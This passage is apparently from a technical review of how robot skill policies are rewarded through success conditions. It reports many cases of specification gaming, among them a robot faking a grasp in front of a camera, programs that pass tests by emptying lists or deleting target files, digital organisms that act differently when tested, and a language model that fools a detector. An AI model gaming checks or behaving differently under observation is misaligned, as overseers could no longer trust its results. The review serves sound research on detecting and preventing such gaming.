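An operator can also supply the reward for undoing an action. In *Inverse Manipulation through Symbolic Planning and Residual Operator Learning* (Yildirim, Rauso and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm pushes a cube across a table and then returns it. The return must satisfy four conditions, which come from restoring the push's preconditions and reversing its effects. A scripted pick-and-place achieves three of them but leaves the cube an average of 16.6 mm from its starting point. A learned policy then has to correct the position while keeping the other three conditions satisfied.

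Each condition has a margin between −1 and 1, which is positive when the condition holds. The reward is the margin of the unfinished condition plus a penalty for any finished condition that becomes false:

*R* = *m*(unfinished) + Σ min(0, *m*(finished)).

When Yildirim and colleagues left out the minimum, the three finished conditions could give a reward of up to 3 per step and the unfinished one at most 1, so the policy earned a high reward by staying still. Its success rate was 10%, the same as with no learned policy. With the minimum, success rose to 90% and the average error fell to 1.4 mm. Each method had ten runs, and random movements succeeded in five of theirs.

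The policy clearly exploited a reward built from conditions, but it did not game the target condition, which stayed false. Success here means only that the cube ended within 1 cm of its starting point. The results omit how hard the arm hit the cube and how often the other three conditions held at the end.

### Effects that the reward does not check

In *SCALAR*, Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) train skills to control a character in the game Craftax, and each skill ends once its add effects hold. They note that the reward does not check the delete effects, so a skill trained alone loses no reward for using too much material or ending in a bad position. For example, a character can satisfy the condition "has iron" by rushing to collect it, but end up next to an enemy with little health.

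They address this by training skills in sequence and counting rewards from later skills toward earlier ones, much as Kartašev and Ögren do with value functions. The system collected a diamond 88.2% of the time, 1.9 times the best baseline's rate.

They also come closer than the other planning systems to examining how a skill succeeds. A language model reads the first successful runs, including the intermediate steps, to correct the operator's preconditions and effects. This can reveal, for example, that a skill collected a missing ingredient along the way. But the language model does not review later runs once it accepts the operator, so it would miss a shortcut that the policy learns afterward. It also reads each run as a list of symbolic facts, so it misses anything those facts don't describe.

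*Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader test of success. When a plan fails, the robot learns a recovery skill, which succeeds if the planner can finish the task from the resulting state. For example, a robot that cannot reach a hammer in a closed drawer learns to pull the drawer open. To save time, the system later uses a learned classifier to predict whether the planner can finish, and bases the reward on that prediction. The system solved about 70% of new tasks in simulation. A physical UR7e arm also used a learned skill to free a Lego block from the corner of a box before inserting it in a tower.

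This reward penalizes damage that prevents the rest of the plan from working, but not other damage. Li and colleagues mention that a skill that pushes a block away from the hammer may also move a nearby drawer, which can make the software's check for an open drawer inaccurate. They retrain the check on the new states. In a block-stacking task, retraining such checks raised success on new problems from 47% to 84%. Retraining keeps the planner's information accurate, but the reward still doesn't penalize the skill for moving the drawer.

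### Practice on physical robots

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024) provides the best practical evidence that a plain success condition works as a training signal. A Boston Dynamics Spot robot practiced on its own for several hours, choosing which skill to work on and using its other skills to reach a suitable starting state. After each attempt it recorded only whether the skill's success condition held, with no distance terms. This was enough to improve its performance on two long tasks. In one of them, the robot could need up to 19 skills in a row before it could practice sweeping toys into a bin.

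The robot had little room to game its conditions because engineers wrote the skills and it learned only a few settings for each. For Place, it chose the horizontal position, while the height and gripper angle were fixed, so it could not learn to drop an object from higher up. The condition also required the object to rest stably on the surface, so a ball that rolled off a slanted table would not count. Other settings leave more room for gaming. The speed of a sweep is adjustable, for example, so training on the success condition would favor a rougher sweep if it got more toys into the bin. Kumar and colleagues did not measure how rough the sweeps were, only whether they succeeded.

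An earlier Lund University project, *Learning of Parameters in Behavior Trees for Movement Skills* (Mayr, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2021), also limited what its robot could learn. The tree's structure was fixed, and the robot learned only numbers such as target positions and search speed. The robot, a KUKA arm, had to move around an obstacle and insert a peg into a hole. The reward included a fixed amount when the tree succeeded, with extra terms for being near the goal and the hole.

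They also added a penalty for being near obstacles,

−1 / (*d* + 0.03)²,

where *d* is the distance in meters. The penalty is about 59 at 10 cm and 1,111 on contact. Mayr and colleagues describe a safe distance as "often a basic requirement", so this term does reflect something they wanted that the tree's success did not cover. While the arm learned to avoid the obstacle, the tree's success required only that the arm end up near the hole.

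Every obstacle-avoidance policy that worked in simulation also worked on the physical arm, without collisions. The peg task counted as a success if the peg went in more than 1 cm. The median success rate was 20% without a search motion, 53% with random search settings and 100% with learned ones. Training directly on the arm took about 75 minutes per policy and also gave a median of 100%. The reported results cover collisions and success, but not how hard the peg pressed.

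The group's next study, *Skill-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Industrial Robot Tasks*, added force as an objective, scored separately from success, because the robot was meant to work near people and fragile objects. The system found a range of solutions, none of which could improve on one objective without getting worse on the other. An operator then chose among them.

When the arm pushed a 2.5 kg object to a target, solutions with higher success rewards needed more force, and some of the gentlest did not complete the push. The success condition, which allowed errors of up to 1 cm and 5 degrees, therefore conflicted with the designers' aim of keeping force low. This is some of the most direct evidence for such a conflict on a real task, although the study did not train a policy on success alone to see how much force it would use.

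For a peg with a tighter fit, the best learned policies succeeded in 96% of attempts on the physical arm, compared with 52.2% for settings chosen by human operators. The operators' settings also used 16.6% more force on average, and the learned policies' successful insertions were 18.1% faster. Training can therefore improve success and speed while reducing force if the reward includes all three, or if improving one also improves the others.

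Other planning systems also add reward terms beyond the planner's stated effect. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the reward for the Pick skill is 1 for a successful grasp but 0 if the robot hits a box on the way, so even a yes-or-no reward can include a rule about the path. *Learning to Plan & Schedule with Reinforcement-Learned Bimanual Robot Skills* (2025) combines rewards for contact, progress and success with a penalty for energy use. An energy penalty can encourage gentle handling or smoother motion, so the formula alone does not show what its designers thought the success condition lacked.

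Later work at Lund dealt more with changing tasks and failures. In *Towards Self-Reliant Robots*, Ahmad (2025) predicts skill settings for new variations of a task from earlier solutions, and uses vision-language models to detect failures and suggest corrections. This helps when a peg does not go in, but if the peg goes in under too much force, the system would suggest a correction only if it treated excessive force as a failure.

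In *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026), a vision-language model checks whether each step of a behavior tree on a physical robot has succeeded. It compares images from just before and after the action and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a strawberry is in the blender. The robot gets up to three attempts before the tree reports the problem to staff. The model could give the same answer whether the robot lowered the strawberry in or threw it in. But the skills are trained to imitate demonstrations and receive no reward for a "yes", so training does not push them toward throwing.

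## Reported cases of success checks met in unintended ways

The Place skill that drops its item is an invented example, but researchers have recorded many real cases of learners meeting success checks in ways nobody planned. Few of these cases involve behavior trees. In most, the success check was a line of code, a set of tests or a person watching a video, used in place of a postcondition.

### Bricks, cameras and empty lists

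In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone, so they added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping the brick. In one version, the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, because the code measured from the wrong point on the brick. The paper doesn't specify which point, but if it was on the underside, flipping the brick would raise that point without a grasp.

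The published reward counts the brick as grasped once it is at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". This is not quite true, because the arm could also flick the brick that high. Many simple conditions rely on the same assumption, that the intended way to meet them is the only way.

The flip made the condition true without a grasp. If a behavior tree used the same faulty measurement for Have Brick, it would start the stacking skill while the gripper was empty. Bricks Stacked would stay false, so the tree would not report overall success, but it also would not identify the failed grasp as the cause. A separate check that the fingers are touching the brick would detect the problem on the next tick.

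Popov and colleagues list two more failures. One was a bad handover, in which the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, the arm kept holding the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Their episodes lasted 150 steps and continued after a success, with a reward of 0.25 for each step with the brick in the air and 1 for each step with the bricks stacked. Over 100 steps, holding the brick earns 25 and a finished stack earns 100. A policy that can stack therefore earns much more by stacking, but each clumsy attempt while it is learning loses reward. The plain postcondition reward avoids this problem because Grasp's episode ends as soon as the brick is up.

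OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People had compared pairs of short video clips and chosen the one that came closer to the goal. Their choices trained a reward model, which was then used to train the robot's policy. The developers fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. In a behavior tree, a condition that checked a touch sensor in the gripper would have detected the failed grasp, but another condition that relied on the same camera might not have.

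The emptied list described in the literature on procedure specifications has also occurred in practice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary search, which varies programs or designs at random and keeps those that score best. In one account, a system called GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg passed them with a program that always returned an empty list. The tests did not check whether the data was preserved. A behavior tree would need another condition to catch this, such as requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

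When another project limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Researchers eventually stopped these tricks by changing the score or forbidding certain behavior. The table gives three more cases from the collection.

| Goal | Check | What passed it | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a program | Output matches stored target files | A program that deleted the target files | Many perfect scores appeared suddenly |
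| Evolve a creature that jumps | Height reached by the block that started lowest | A long pole that fell head first and swung its foot into the air | Scores rose almost tenfold |
| Brake a landing aircraft gently | Low force on the aircraft, cable and pilot | A force so large that the number overflowed to zero | Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once |

The jumping check replaced an earlier version that measured the height of the creature's center of gravity, because some creatures scored well by being tall and standing still. The new check prevented this, but creatures could still satisfy it by somersaulting.

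In all three cases, someone looked more closely because the scores were implausibly good. A dropped item in the warehouse would barely change the scores, so they would not prompt the same scrutiny.

A result may also hold only during the check. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to eliminate every mutation that made them copy faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. But the test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria noticed because copying rates in the main population began to rise again.

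Randomizing the test inputs helped only partly. An organism that used its faster method half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by measuring copying rates in the main population. An ordinary Sequence has a similar advantage because it rechecks its conditions while the robot works. A single test before a skill enters the tree, like Cai and colleagues' one simulated run, is closer to Ofria's original method.

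### Pushing instead of grasping

The behavior in *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) is less clearly gaming. The study trained a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning in simulation. The reward was 1 if the success check passed and 0 otherwise. In one task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, moved it and set it down, but after reinforcement learning the policy pushed the can across the table. It also learned to push in a task that required placing one object beside another.

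The researchers call this behavior "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut, and present it as a discovery. They did not consider it a fault, so they did not try to fix it.

Pushing the can does what the task instruction asks. RLinf's *RL with RoboTwin Benchmark*, a documentation page for training software that includes the same task, describes it as "Move a can to beside the pot", while its descriptions of some other tasks explicitly tell the robot to pick the object up. Pushing also avoids the risk of dropping the can. Reinforcement learning raised success on this task from 28.1% to 61.2%.

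Still, a designer might have wanted the robot to grasp the can for reasons that the success check did not include. A pushed can might spill if it is open, scratch the table, or knock into other objects. Pushing games the condition if the designer cared about any of these, and is otherwise a better method. We cannot tell which from the success check.

Lehman and colleagues had to make similar judgments. One group of researchers searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped over and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate solution.

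The policy may have learned to push because pushing was more reliable than grasping. Before reinforcement learning, the policy failed in 72% of attempts. Speed is probably not the main reason, since the reward in *SimpleVLA-RL* has no step penalty. A slow success earns as much as a fast one if it comes within the time limit. The paper shows examples of pushing but does not compare its success rate with that of grasping.

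The training settings also made it easier for the policy to depart from the demonstrations. The researchers made its actions more random during training and left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy. With that penalty, the robot might have continued to grasp the can. The penalty could preserve behavior the designer wanted but never wrote down, although it could also prevent useful discoveries.

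The warehouse tree would also succeed if the robot pushed the item into the goal area. It checks Item Placed before Have Item, so if Move happens to nudge the item there, the whole job succeeds without a grasp. To require a grasp, the designer would need a condition that records whether the robot has lifted the item. Place can't push the item as freely, because it loses control if it lets go of the item outside the goal area.

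### From anecdotes to rates

These cases show that gaming happens, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" selection. Nobody counted the experiments in which the check worked as intended, so the rate of gaming can't be calculated. Popov and colleagues likewise describe three failures but don't say how many versions of the reward they tried.

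The selection of reported cases could bias our impression in either direction. Amusing failures are more likely to be retold than uneventful successes. But researchers often fix a faulty check without mentioning it, and they may not notice mild gaming, such as a robot putting things down a little too hard, or think it worth reporting.

Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between the intended goal and the score is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises researchers. This is an informed judgment about surprises, not an estimate of what share of experiments go wrong. To estimate that share, researchers have to label every run by a standard separate from the reward. Several have done this for learned success checks.

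### Learned success checks

A condition such as "the toy is on the towel" is hard to write as code when the robot has only a camera, so designers increasingly use a vision-language model to check it. The model's mistakes then change which states count as success. *RoboReward* (2026) found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

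A policy can learn to trigger false positives like the one with the monkey. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether a simulated robot had completed a nut assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. To prevent this, the paper uses demonstrations to improve the model's prompt.

*SOLE-R1* compared reward models on 40 tasks by training policies from random behavior with no other reward. Policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge reached at least 50% true success on 7 tasks, and those trained with Gemini on 5. Most of the other policies failed because they learned behavior that the model scored highly but that did not complete the task. Across all the models, typical errors included missing brief events, misjudging objects partly out of view, and giving credit when an object was only near its goal.

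The study's own reward model did much better, reaching 50% true success on 24 tasks. Its training data included imperfect attempts as well as expert demonstrations. The researchers inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations and reversed parts of real videos to give the model examples of lost progress. Removing the imperfect attempts substantially increased failures from gaming. When they were included, the remaining failures came more often from a reward too flat or noisy to learn from.

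False negatives in a success check usually harm training less than false positives. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) randomly corrupted the reward for a robot task and found that performance fell sharply as false positives increased, while false negatives did much less harm. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found false positives more harmful. In its experiments, an agent learned faster with no reward for following instructions than with one that contained false positives. Rewarding later steps when earlier ones were unfinished was particularly damaging, because the agent got stuck repeating useless actions. An ordinary Sequence gives some protection against this because it ticks its children in order.

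Even a check that wrongly rejects a very large share of correct answers may only delay learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), language models received a reward only if their answer was correct and a language detector did not classify it as English. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese. Another, OLMo, learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the detector. OLMo clearly passed the check in an unintended way, but the researchers had deliberately made the check faulty, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary training.

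The simplest way to reduce false positives is to require higher confidence before counting a run as a success. *VLAW* (2026) found that its success detector classified too many failed runs as successes when it gave a direct yes-or-no answer. The researchers therefore counted a run as successful only if the model's probability for "yes" exceeded 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives on 40 hand-labeled runs.

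### Opening the wrong drawer

A higher threshold does not help when the model scores the wrong outcome as highly as the right one. *CriticHack* examined this with the drawer task described earlier. The robot had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer instead in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training with each reward, in percentage points. Its last column also counts successful runs in which the robot opened the upper drawer too.

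| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer instead | Upper drawer opened in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| True success signal | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |
| Robometer with other objects reset | +14.1 | +1.9 | +4.7 |

The result also held on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials per condition. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. The rate was 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true signal.

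The true signal is, in effect, an accurate postcondition for the middle drawer that doesn't cover the upper one. Training on it raised the share of runs that opened the upper drawer by 5.0 percentage points. Runs that passed the check and opened both drawers accounted for 3.4 points of that increase, and failed runs accounted for the other 1.6. This is direct evidence that training on a correct success condition can increase an unwanted side effect, but it is weak because the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.6 to 9.6 points. In a similar experiment with a different starting policy and drawer layout, the share hardly changed.

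Robometer was barely better than chance at telling a successful run from one that had opened the wrong drawer. Given one of each at random, it scored the success higher only about 54% of the time. The usual test compares successes with failures of all kinds, and there the figure was about 85%. Wrong-drawer runs had little effect on that figure because they were only about 17% of the failures. A designer who saw it alongside a rising success rate would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

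The paper explains the increase with a formula for training that penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting behavior. If π₀ is the starting policy, *r*(τ) the reward for a run τ, and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy produces each run with probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(*r*(τ)/β).

As training begins to move the policy away from π₀, the relative growth of an outcome *c* is proportional to

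E[*r* | *c*] − E[*r*],

which is the average reward for that outcome minus the average for all runs. For Robometer, the overall average was 0.32. Successful runs averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs 0.61, so both became more common at the expense of runs that achieved little.

The same formula applies to a yes-or-no condition. Suppose a starting policy places an item gently in 10% of attempts, drops it into the goal area in 10% and fails in 80%. Item Placed returns 1 for both the gentle placement and the drop, so training makes both more common at the same rate. As the penalty for changing the policy approaches zero, each approaches 50% of attempts. Drops become five times as common even though the reward does not favor speed. The formula is only approximate for the study's main experiments, because training can also create new behavior.

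A designer can make this comparison before training by running the starting policy, labeling the outcomes and checking whether the unwanted outcome scores above the runs it could replace. This took 120 to 512 runs in the study, while training once took 5,040. The prediction was correct in all nine of the paper's main comparisons, and the researchers had made seven of those predictions in advance. In one comparison, a robot had to stack a red cube that stood next to a similar decoy. The researchers correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. The rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

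The check still depends on someone specifying the unwanted outcome. For example, it would flag a reward for Place only if a person or sensor had labeled some runs as drops.

The last row of the table shows the paper's fix. After each simulated run, the software moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer, so the robot gets no credit for moving the wrong drawer. The fix worked about as well as the true success signal and needed no labels. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any object not named in the instruction moved, failed because the robot often nudged other drawers even in successful runs.

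The repair removes the reward for opening the upper drawer but does not penalize opening it, and the robot still opened that drawer more often than before. The repair would also fail to detect damage to the object the instruction names, such as a cracked corner.

Robometer's published training method ends an episode when the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of drawer runs, this test passed 89% of the failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, but only 73% of the true successes. A tree that used the test as a postcondition would often move on with the wrong drawer open. The tree could catch this failure with a position sensor on the middle drawer, but not with another condition that used Robometer.

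### When training changes the condition

In the cases so far, the check stayed fixed while the policy learned to satisfy it. In *Lightweight and Faithful Visual Condition Checking in Behavior Trees*, Moon and Cohen (2026) instead trained the checks, which are the tree's condition leaves. Each condition is a question about an image, such as "Is the target object directly in front of the agent?" GPT-4.1-mini can answer these questions, but it takes more than 63 seconds per episode. They replaced it with a small neural network that answers every question in the tree in about 0.09 seconds.

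If the network learns only from a reward for completing the task, it isn't directly trained to give correct answers. Its answers determine which action the tree selects, so a false answer earns reward if it leads to a useful action. For example, a condition that checks for a hole to the left might start returning "yes" whenever moving left is a bad idea. Moon and Cohen call this semantic drift.

To prevent it, they first train the network on a limited number of answers from GPT-4.1-mini. During reinforcement learning, they add a penalty when the network's output differs from those answers. The results below are averages over seven tasks, including card games and grid worlds.

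| Training | Task success | Agreement with GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Reward only | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| Labels, then reward | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| Labels, then reward with a weak penalty | 79.9% | 89.5% |
| Labels, then reward with a strong penalty | 78.0% | 91.9% |

The penalty kept the conditions close to their intended meaning without lowering average success. The labels cost only about $97 for all seven tasks, with four training runs each.

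Task success alone can hide the drift. In a small version of FrozenLake, where an agent has to cross ice without falling into a hole, the network trained only on reward succeeded in 97.75% of episodes but agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 73% of answers. When GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions, the tree succeeded in 98.25% of episodes. The network may have corrected some of GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes, but that high success rate makes it unlikely that GPT-4.1-mini gave wrong answers about a quarter of the time.

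In blackjack, the network trained only on reward won 44% of episodes, compared with 36.75% when GPT-4.1-mini answered instead. The two gave the same answer only 58.5% of the time. Some of the difference in wins may be luck, but the network may also have found a better strategy than the one in the tree. As with pushing the can, this might suit a designer who only wants to win, but it would not suit one who wants to understand the tree's decisions by reading it, because the conditions no longer match their labels.

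Drift could cause more trouble when a designer reuses a condition, because a false answer that happens to select a good action in one tree may select a bad one in another. If the condition is also a skill's postcondition, the skill will learn to satisfy the condition's new meaning. A solver's check for trivial conditions might not catch this drift.

Moon and Cohen avoided a more serious problem by taking the reward from the game rather than the tree. If a designer rewarded a postcondition for returning success, the easiest solution would be to return success in every state. The penalty for disagreeing with the labels would discourage this if it outweighed the reward.
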